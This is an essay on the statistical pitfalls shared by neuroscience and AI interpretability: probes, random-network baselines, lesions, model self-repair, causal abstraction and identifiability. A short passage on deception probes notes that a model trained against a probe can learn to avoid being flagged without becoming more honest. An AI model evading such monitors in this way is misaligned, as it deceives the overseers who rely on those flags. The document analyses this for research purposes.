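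An explanation of how a population of neurons produces behaviour holds only if later parts of the system keep getting the information they use. This can happen because the code is stable, because it changes only in ways that don't affect those parts (changes in their null space), or because those parts adapt. Stable geometry helps a researcher recognise the same code after its neurons have changed, but it doesn't show that later parts can still use the code, since they may have no way of applying the transformation the researcher found between the old and new activity.

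The transformation also needs to be tested, because a flexible enough one could make two unrelated codes look alike. For two versions of a language model, researchers could fit the transformation on one set of texts and use it to translate a feature's direction from the old version to the new one. They could then check, on different texts, whether changing activity along the original direction in the old version has the same effect on the output as changing it along the translated direction in the new one.

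## Information that can be decoded but may not be used

Researchers often say that part of a brain or a model represents something if its activity correlates with that thing, or if a decoder can recover it from the activity, but this standard is too easy to meet. A powerful enough decoder could identify a face from the activity of the light-sensitive cells in someone's eye, because that activity contains the whole image, but those cells don't recognise anyone. A decoding result can also arise by chance.

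### The neural correlates of consciousness

In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed studying consciousness scientifically by looking for its neural correlates. Researchers now define these as the smallest set of neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a particular experience. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) explains why Crick and Koch started with vision. Some people with brain damage have "blindsight" and can walk around obstacles despite having no experience of seeing. When each eye gets a very different picture, a person sees first one and then the other, although neither picture changes. Brain activity that switches along with the experience is a candidate correlate. Crick expected researchers to find the correlates by the end of the century, and Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that they would within 25 years.

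People who consciously see a picture also tend to pay attention to it, remember it and prepare to report it. In early experiments, people said when they saw something, and researchers often found activity in the prefrontal cortex at that moment. Critics replied that this activity might come from the reporting rather than the seeing. Other researchers therefore showed one eye a face moving left and the other a house moving right, and used people's eye movements to work out which picture they were seeing. The signal then seemed to come from the back of the brain, but critics found confounds in these experiments too. Itay Yaron surveyed more than 400 experiments and could largely predict from each one's design alone which theory of consciousness it would support.

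### A test that both sides agreed on

Two leading theories of consciousness disagree about the roles of the front and back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, we become conscious of information when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as an integrated whole. Its supporters think this network is mainly at the back of the cortex.

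In 2018 supporters of both theories began designing an experiment with neutral researchers, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called an adversarial collaboration. They agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan and was published before the results were announced. Dehaene, Koch and Tononi were among its authors.

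*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. The team tested 256 people: 120 with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, 102 with sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, facing in different directions, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two target images, so only some categories mattered to the task. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

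| What the team measured | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| What a decoder can read | Predicted that prefrontal activity would carry the image's category and direction. Category was there, but direction was mostly missing. | Predicted that decoding would work best at the back of the cortex. It did. |
| How activity changes over time | Predicted a prefrontal burst when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Only the first occurred. | Predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the image. It did, at a small share of electrodes. |
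| Which areas synchronise | Predicted brief synchrony between prefrontal and category-selective areas. The agreed measure did not show it, but an exploratory one did. | Predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex. The team found only brief synchrony. |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for GNWT. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of two bursts. Electrodes in visual areas did show this pattern, so the method could detect it. The most serious failure for IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony.

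Decoding did much less to separate the theories. A decoder using the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. Both regions therefore contained category information, so the decoding results couldn't show which region, if either, produced the experience. Supporters of IIT had not treated the decoding test as critical, because their theory is about how a network affects itself, not what an outside observer can read from it.

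### What agreeing in advance achieved

Koch conceded his bet in June 2023, when the team first presented the results, but neither side gave up its theory. Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, said the results supported the view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. She suggested that limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony, and the team had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene emphasised that the prefrontal cortex had responded even to images that didn't matter to the task, as his theory predicted. He suggested that people's minds had wandered before the images disappeared. He also argued that prefrontal cells with different preferences are so intermingled that an electrode pooling signals from tens of thousands of them could miss the information they carry.

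A later defence of GNWT, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, objects that every image was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing. Ferrante and colleagues chose clear images deliberately, because a mechanism that is necessary for consciousness should be present when people plainly see something, and nobody can blame its absence on a weak signal. The failed predictions are therefore informative, but the successful ones are much less so. Visual neurons respond selectively even under anaesthesia, so activity that lasts as long as an image could also accompany unconscious processing.

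Without the agreement, supporters of GNWT could have published the prefrontal burst as confirmation, and supporters of IIT could have done the same with the lasting activity at the back of the cortex. Because both sides had said beforehand what would count against their theories, the failures are on record too. The agreement changed no one's mind, as Kahneman had warned. He told the organisers that when adversaries meet an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to accommodate it. Both sides could do this because the experiment tested claims about brain regions and timing, which they can revise while keeping the mathematical or computational core of their theories.

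Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen draw a harsher conclusion, arguing that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful, as Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes more of the problem to the measurements, since several theories share the predictions that current methods can test. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record single neurons much more widely than in people.

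### A dead salmon and other false positives

Brain imaging had a more basic problem in that some of its findings were false positives. An fMRI scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and software tests each one for a response. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 seemed to respond, including a cluster in the salmon's brain.

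The team had used a threshold of p = 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes about once in a thousand tests. If a researcher tests 100,000 units at this threshold and none of them has anything to do with the stimulus, about

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

will pass anyway. The expected number is the same if neighbouring units tend to be active together, but the false hits then come in clumps, which look like brain regions. Real effects don't rescue the list either. Suppose 100 of the units do respond to the stimulus and the test detects 80 of them. The researcher then has about 180 hits, and more than half are false.

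The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For 100,000 tests, requiring p < 0.0000005 (0.05/100,000) keeps the chance of any false hit below 5%, but it also misses weak real effects. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the salmon's responses disappeared. Corrections can also fail. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues analysed scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task, and some common methods found false clusters in up to 70% of analyses instead of the expected 5%.

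Circular analysis makes false positives look like strong effects. Suppose a researcher scans 16 people, looks for voxels whose activity correlates with a personality score, and keeps those with p < 0.001. With so few people, only voxels with a correlation of at least 0.74 pass, so the average correlation in the chosen voxels will be at least that high even if the data are pure noise. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues traced many of the surprisingly high correlations in social neuroscience to this mistake. Researchers can avoid it by choosing voxels with one part of the data and measuring the correlation in another. Larger samples also help, because with 100 people the same threshold corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.32.

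Interpretability researchers can make the same mistakes. Of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, about 459 should correlate by chance with any given concept at p = 0.001. A researcher who picks the features that best separate two sets of texts, then reports how well they separate those same texts, is doing circular analysis.

### From activity back to thoughts

Suppose a brain region is active when people feel fear. Inferring that a person was afraid because the region was active is an example of what Russell Poldrack called reverse inference in 2006. He pointed out that the inference is weaker the more often the region is active when people are doing something else.

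He worked through the example of Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a database of published experiments, it was active in about 19% of comparisons involving language and 8.5% of the others. If language and no language were equally likely beforehand, activity in Broca's area would raise the probability of language to

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69

This is some evidence, but much less than the area's reputation suggests.

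The same reasoning applies when a feature labelled "deception" becomes active in a language model and someone concludes that the model is deceiving its user. The feature may also be active when the model summarises a spy novel or warns about a scam. Researchers therefore need to know how often it is active when the model is being honest, including when it is writing honestly about deception. They can't learn this by collecting examples of deception that activate the feature.

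### Probes for information a model doesn't need

Information can be decoded correctly and still play no part in the behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, who could decode from much of the visual system what category of object people were looking at. They then tested whether the objects that were easiest to decode were also the ones people categorised fastest, and found that this was true in only some of the areas.

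Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2021. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property such as tense did not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the models' activity. The same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activity and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably indicate how much removing it would worsen the model's predictions.

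Transformers probably carry a lot of unused information, because whatever the first layers write to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For example, a word's spelling might be decodable halfway through the model even if no later computation uses it.

A probe can also learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be category 7 and "run" always category 3, and trained a probe to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned an arbitrary labelling, so a probe that does well has memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted this score from the probe's score on a real task, such as identifying nouns and verbs, and called the difference selectivity (neuroscientists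 use the word differently). Some popular probes were very accurate on the real task but had low selectivity, because they were nearly as accurate on the control task.

### Explanations of random networks

A more demanding check is to replace the model with an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets all the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, to random numbers, then runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network. Many measurements of the random network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, not corrected for the number of tests), and a probe could predict this better than chance.

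Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations but not the probe's success, which has a different cause. A random network still turns different words into different patterns of activity. If reviews containing "awful" produce different patterns from reviews containing "wonderful", a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn to tell them apart. The information is real, but it came from the text, and the network has done nothing useful with it.

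The paper's remedy is to compare the trained model with many random ones. Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of probe on B random networks, and k of them score at least as well as the trained model. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which 3 match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applies this test to three kinds of information that researchers have reported finding with probes:

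- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- **Geography.** In the small language model Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. It already explained about 45% of the variation using the vectors that enter the first layer. Passing these through random layers reduced the figure to about 38% by the end, whereas the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was clear.

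The geography result shows that the comparison can narrow a claim without refuting it. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that language models represent space. For this small model, the test supports the narrower claim that most of the decodable geography is in its word vectors and its layers add a little. The sentiment result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment, because the probe used a thousand sentences and averaged over all the words in a review. A harder task that no list of words could solve might distinguish the trained model from the random ones.

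Other interpretability tools can also give similar results for trained and random networks. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced similar pictures even after the researchers randomised the network's weights. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. A feature that is active on one particular word is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

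### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first say which questions it should answer, such as what the model outputs if we switch off a certain neuron. They would then say what form the explanation may take and how they measure its errors. If q is a question, M(q) the model's actual answer and E(q) the answer the explanation gives, its quality is the average of

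D(M(q), E(q))

over all the questions, where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For an ordinary probe, the questions are about what label goes with each input, and the average error is the share it gets wrong. None of these questions asks what happens when the information changes, so the probe's accuracy can't show that the model uses it.

Researchers would also report how much the explanation varies between datasets and random seeds, and compare it with specific alternatives. Different comparisons rule out different things:

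| Comparison | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The probe succeeded by chance |
| Give words arbitrary labels | The probe memorised the words |
| Randomise all the weights | The input and architecture were enough |
| Randomise one block of layers | Those layers' training made no difference |
| Rotate the activity at random | Any set of directions would look as meaningful |

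None of these takes much computation. Some need only one more pass through the model, and 20 random versions are enough to reach p < 0.05.

One objection is that these requirements would slow down a young field that still needs to explore. The paper exempts work that only generates hypotheses, which seems right as long as researchers don't later present the hypotheses as findings. Another objection is that better tools would solve the problem without new statistics. But many improvements so far, including control tasks and random baselines, are themselves statistical checks that researchers introduced one method at a time. A more serious limitation is that researchers can still choose questions that suit an explanation they favour. The proposal makes this choice visible, much as the consciousness researchers' agreement did, but leaves it to readers to object.

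### When decoding is enough

Sometimes a reliable signal is enough, even if its mechanism is unknown. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her house. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Critics suggested that hearing the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues had another patient use the two kinds of imagery to answer yes or no, and he answered five of six factual questions correctly. His answers are very hard to explain as automatic responses, and reaching that conclusion didn't require a theory of consciousness.

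Probes can serve a similar purpose in AI models. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. A company could use such a probe to decide which conversations a person should check, even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads.

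A monitor should still be more accurate than reading what the model writes, or take less computation, and it has to work in the conversations where people will rely on it, which some truth probes do not. Comparisons with random networks matter less for a monitor. If a random network's activity is enough to identify dangerous requests, the probe is a text classifier, and it may be a good one.

Whether the model uses the information matters again once developers train the model further. Training that removes the signal will tend to change the model's behaviour if that behaviour depends on the information, but otherwise the signal can disappear while the behaviour stays the same. This is most likely when developers reward a model for responses that the probe doesn't flag, because the model can then learn to avoid being flagged without becoming more honest.

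## What removing or changing a part shows

Researchers remove or change a part of a brain or a model to test whether a behaviour depends on it. The results are easy to misread, because removing a part that matters may change nothing, and removing a part can ruin a behaviour it doesn't help to compute.

### Necessity, sufficiency and causal role

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the other candidate parts are switched off. It is causally relevant if some change to it, in some circumstances, changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the specific operation it performs, the inputs it acts on, and the later parts that use the result. As Hu and colleagues point out, the same effect of an intervention may fit several accounts of a part's role. For example, removing one transistor from a simulated microprocessor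 can stop a particular video game from running, but no single transistor computes a game.

Suppose a system's output is max(A, B), the larger of two signals, and both signals are at 5. Removing either one by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 5, because the other is sufficient to keep it there. Removing both takes the output to 0. Since neither signal is necessary, a researcher who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Both are causally relevant, because raising either one from 5 to 8 would raise the output to 8.

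Removing parts in combination would reveal whether several do the same job, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs, and testing every pair would still miss cases where three neurons do the same job.

Brains have this kind of redundancy. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, makes an animal move its eyes. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble making eye movements, while animals that lose both have lasting trouble.

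### A decision signal in the parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) has long been a leading candidate for where monkeys make simple visual decisions. When a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving and answers by looking at a target, many LIP neurons gradually fire faster or slower. Their firing rate changes more steeply when the motion is stronger, so they seem to be adding up evidence about its direction.

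In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues compared LIP with MT, the motion-sensitive area that Salzman and colleagues had stimulated. They measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same (0.5 is no better than guessing). The average was 0.70 in LIP and only 0.54 in MT.

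The team then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The drug was working in LIP, because it made the monkeys choose targets on the opposite side about 9% less often in another task, where they could look at either of two targets. The monkeys therefore seemed able to judge motion without LIP, even though its activity predicted their decisions better than MT's did.

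Katz and colleagues checked whether other neurons had taken over LIP's job. The monkeys' performance did not change within or across sessions. Silencing LIP also had no clear effect when both targets were on the side of space that the silenced hemisphere handles, so the other hemisphere was probably not compensating.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find compensation. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, in four monkeys, and tracked the effect from trial to trial. At first the monkeys avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by the 500th, although the neurons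 were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Averaging over a whole session could hide a bias that fades like this.

These results show that LIP is causally relevant to the decisions, but leave its role uncertain. We would expect a bias against one side if LIP adds up evidence for targets on that side, but also if it helps the animal attend to that side. An effect on sensitivity to the evidence would better distinguish these explanations, but Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent effect. The layout of the experiment also matters. Katz and colleagues had placed a target in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and noted that nobody had tried placing the moving pattern there. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* reports that Freedman and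 colleagues also inactivated LIP and found that it has a causal role in evaluating the stimulus itself.

### Sudden silence and lasting damage

The risk in the LIP experiments was concluding that an area doesn't matter when it does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that researchers can also make the opposite mistake. The team studied zebra finches, whose courtship song depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives signals from another area called Nif. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds' songs deteriorated within about 20 minutes and resembled the babbling of young birds. But when the team permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, their songs were back to normal when they began singing again two days later, even though the silencing had seemed to be strong evidence that Nif helps to produce the song.

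Relearning cannot explain the recovery, because these birds had not sung in between. To see what happened in those two days, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped at once, then recovered over hours and days, and so did the song. The likely explanation is that HVC generates the song's timing itself but needs a certain level of input to work. When that input suddenly stops, many of its neurons cannot reach their firing threshold until they adjust. A simulation of HVC with this kind of adjustment recovered similarly, although Otchy and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms.

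They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to make timed lever presses. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the presses, yet rats can still make them after permanently losing a much larger part of it. One of the silenced rats did so ten days after the team removed the area. Jensen and colleagues later found stable firing in the motor cortex during these presses, so neurons can fire in the same way for weeks during a movement that an animal could make without them.

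Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but not any information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. A power supply, for example, is permissive. Suddenly silencing an area cannot show which kind it is. Permanent damage can help, but it is not conclusive, because a brain that can work around a silent LIP may also work around the loss of an area that used to do something important.

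### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate for missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through any later part of the model. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the loss of direct effect with the fall in the score. If the replacement reduces the direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

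They found self-repair in models of various sizes and families, on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair is simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If D is the change in the head's direct effect, the score changes by

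(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × D

Suppose the original score is 12, D is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2% change in scale repairs almost half the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute some of the rest to neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier layers write, and that cancel less when those layers write less.

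The monkeys took hundreds of trials to adapt to the loss of LIP, but a model's weights do not change during these tests, so self-repair happens within a single forward pass. Researchers therefore cannot observe an early deficit before it fades. Instead, they can hold every later part at its original activity and measure what the missing part contributed before any repair, which neuroscientists cannot do in a brain.

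### The replacement and the measure

Removing a part of a model means replacing its output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. Rushing and Nanda tried three replacements for the output of a head in the last attention layer of a small model: zero, the head's average output, and its output on other text. Using zero sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. A researcher who had tried only zero might have concluded that the head worked against the correct token.

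Setting a part's activity to zero can mislead, partly because the part may never be at zero in normal use. More generally, an intervention can create a combination of activity that the model never reaches on its own. Suppose neurons A and B are always either both at 0 or both at 1, and a later neuron computes max(0, B − A). The later neuron is at 0 on every real input. If we set A to 0 while B is at 1, the later neuron becomes active and may change the output. That effect is real, but we can't learn from it what A does in the working model. Using A's activity from another text may not help, because A may be at 0 there too. Changing A and B together would help, as would checking whether the altered activity falls within the range that ordinary text produces.

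The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment tests. Patching activity from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt can reveal a part that carries the landmark's location. The same part may seem to do nothing if the activity comes from a sentence about the Pantheon, because the Pantheon is also in Rome.

Hu and colleagues note that patching results can also vary with the measure used. Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, and a patch reduces the lead of "Rome" in score by 2 points. If the lead was 7, the probability of "Rome" falls from 99.9% to 99.3%. If the lead was 1, it falls from 73% to 27%. The two effects are equal if researchers measure scores, but the second is much larger if they measure probabilities.

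### Separating rival accounts in mouse premotor cortex

Interventions are more informative when researchers choose them to distinguish between specific explanations. In one task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks to the left or right. While it waits, neural activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres indicates which way it will lick. Decoding cannot show how the hemispheres work together to hold this choice, because the choice can be read from either one.

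Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced one hemisphere or both during the wait. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres. Different accounts of how the mouse remembers its choice predict different results:

| Account | Silence one side | Silence both sides | Cut the connection |
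|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own copy and gets no help | That side stays lost | Both stay lost | Both keep the choice |
| Each side keeps its own copy and can restore the other's | That side recovers | Both stay lost | Both keep the choice |
| The two sides hold one copy between them | Both are lost | Both stay lost | Both are lost |
| Another region restores both | That side recovers | Both recover | Both keep the choice |

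When the team silenced one side, that side recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the signal did not return. After the cut, each side could maintain the signal alone. Only the second account predicts all three results. Silencing only one side would not have distinguished the second account from the last, because both predict the same recovery.

The effect of silencing one hemisphere varied between animals. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one. In some mice, each hemisphere kept encoding the mouse's choice while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished the choice signal in the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. The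 asymmetry reversed in other mice trained with the pole on the left. A part's role can therefore depend on how an individual learned the task, and an average over many mice would have described neither arrangement correctly.

Similar reasoning can identify a region that controls others. Briefly disturbing a region should have a lasting effect if it sets the state of the others, but the effect should soon disappear if each region holds its own copy of the signal. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reports that briefly silencing the superior colliculus on one side can persistently bias the choice signal in the premotor cortex.

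### Matching a model to an algorithm

Interpretability researchers use a formal method called causal abstraction to test claims about the roles of a model's parts. They propose a simple algorithm for a task, match its intermediate steps to parts of the model, and check whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the model.

A network that adds three numbers might compute x + y and then add z, or compute y + z and then add x. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so checking the network's outputs can't show which one it uses. To test this, researchers can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activity thought to carry the intermediate sum with activity from a run on (5, 1, 1). If that activity carries x + y, its value is now 6, and the network should output 6 + 3 = 9. If it carries y + z, its value is now 2, and the output should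 be 1 + 2 = 3. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the one expected from the proposed algorithm.

This is patching with a precise prediction, which makes it a much harder test than checking whether the output changes. But an intermediate sum may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first have to find it. They use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activity into new coordinates. They replace the coordinates that represent the sum, then apply φ in reverse to get back to ordinary activity. In most studies φ is linear, such as a rotation.

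Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some φ will match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity and that some pattern of activity can produce each output. A sufficiently flexible φ can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activity, compute the intermediate sum itself, and produce altered activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

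Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Using nonlinear maps, the team matched randomly initialised language models to the algorithm with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, although these models had learned nothing. They also matched the smallest trained models they tested, which could not do the task either.

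This problem resembles that of a probe that learns the task itself, so using interventions does not automatically prevent that kind of error. Restricting φ to linear functions removes the problem, but some models appear to store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, though they found that simpler maps were enough as training went on. It would therefore help to report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, alongside the same results for random networks. If a simple map works on the trained model and fails on the random ones, the match probably reflects something the model learned.

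### What a claim about a role should predict

If removing or changing a part changes behaviour, the part is causally relevant for the inputs, replacement and measure used in the experiment. If behaviour doesn't change, the part was not necessary under those conditions. To establish the part's causal role, researchers also need to say what it does and predict a result they would not expect if it did something else.

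When people have to cancel a movement they have already begun, a region in the right frontal lobe becomes active. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the philosopher Aliya Rumana uses this example to show that knowing the location doesn't explain how a later signal can stop an earlier one. In 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the stop signal takes a shorter pathway and catches up. That is a claim about a role, and it makes predictions about timing and which connection matters. Rumana regards finding the location as an essential first step, because researchers then knew which connections to examine.

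Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, an attention head passes information about "Nobel" to a neuron that raises the score of "Prize". If we remove the head and the score falls, that fits this account, but it also fits one in which the head raises the score directly. On the first account, removing the head should make the neuron less active, and should matter much less for "world peace". If we then restore the neuron's normal activity while leaving the head out, the score should mostly recover. If it doesn't, the head affects "Prize" mainly by another route.

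## Several explanations that fit the same system

Experiments on the parts of a brain or a model can rule out some explanations and still leave several that fit. Statisticians use the term identifiability for whether the evidence can single out one of them. The equation x + y = 10 does not identify x and y, because many pairs of numbers satisfy it. Adding the equation x − y = 2 identifies them as x = 6 and y = 4. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability, defining an explanation as identifiable if no rival meets the same standards.

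Explanations can fail to be identifiable for two reasons. First, different systems can behave in the same way, so we can't tell from behaviour alone what is inside them, though we can find out by measuring their internals. Second, several descriptions can fit a single system that we have already measured completely, and then more measurement doesn't help. Researchers who can read every number in a model mostly face the second problem.

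### One rhythm from many circuits

The best-known example of different systems producing the same behaviour comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three types of neuron there fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to tune its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm.

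They simulated a circuit of three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell at a nearly fixed voltage. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different electrical properties. The combinations gave 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as burst length, with recordings from 99 lobsters. 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the animals' normal range on all 15 features. These circuits included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. Two circuits with very similar rhythms differed at least threefold in every strength the team compared.

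Only 0.1% of the working circuits had the remaining synapse set above 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals. Studying one circuit would not have revealed that its strength matters much more than the other settings.

Averaging over animals can hide what a circuit needs to work. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two strengths is 12. Circuits with strengths of 2 and 6, or 6 and 2, both work. The average of these two circuits has strengths of 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so it would not work.

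The simulations show only that circuits could vary this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits do. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* reports that measured properties of the same identified neurons vary two- to sixfold between crabs. This variation is large, but much smaller than the hundredfold range in the simulations.

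Disturbing neural circuits can reveal differences between them that aren't visible in their normal rhythms. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* describes two species of crab in which the rhythms of different individuals broke down at different temperatures. Under heating, the rhythms broke down in so many ways that no single description fitted, while under cooling most slowed down and then the same types of neuron dropped out in the same order. A researcher who tested only cold would have seen much less of the variation.

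### One pattern, many sets of axes

Even a system as simple as a point in a plane can be described in different ways. The point (2, 2) is 2 units along each of the usual axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we turn the axes by 45°, they become u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (−1, 1)/√2, and the same point is 2√2 (about 2.83) units along u and 0 along v. Both descriptions are exact, so we can't find out which axes are right by measuring the point more precisely.

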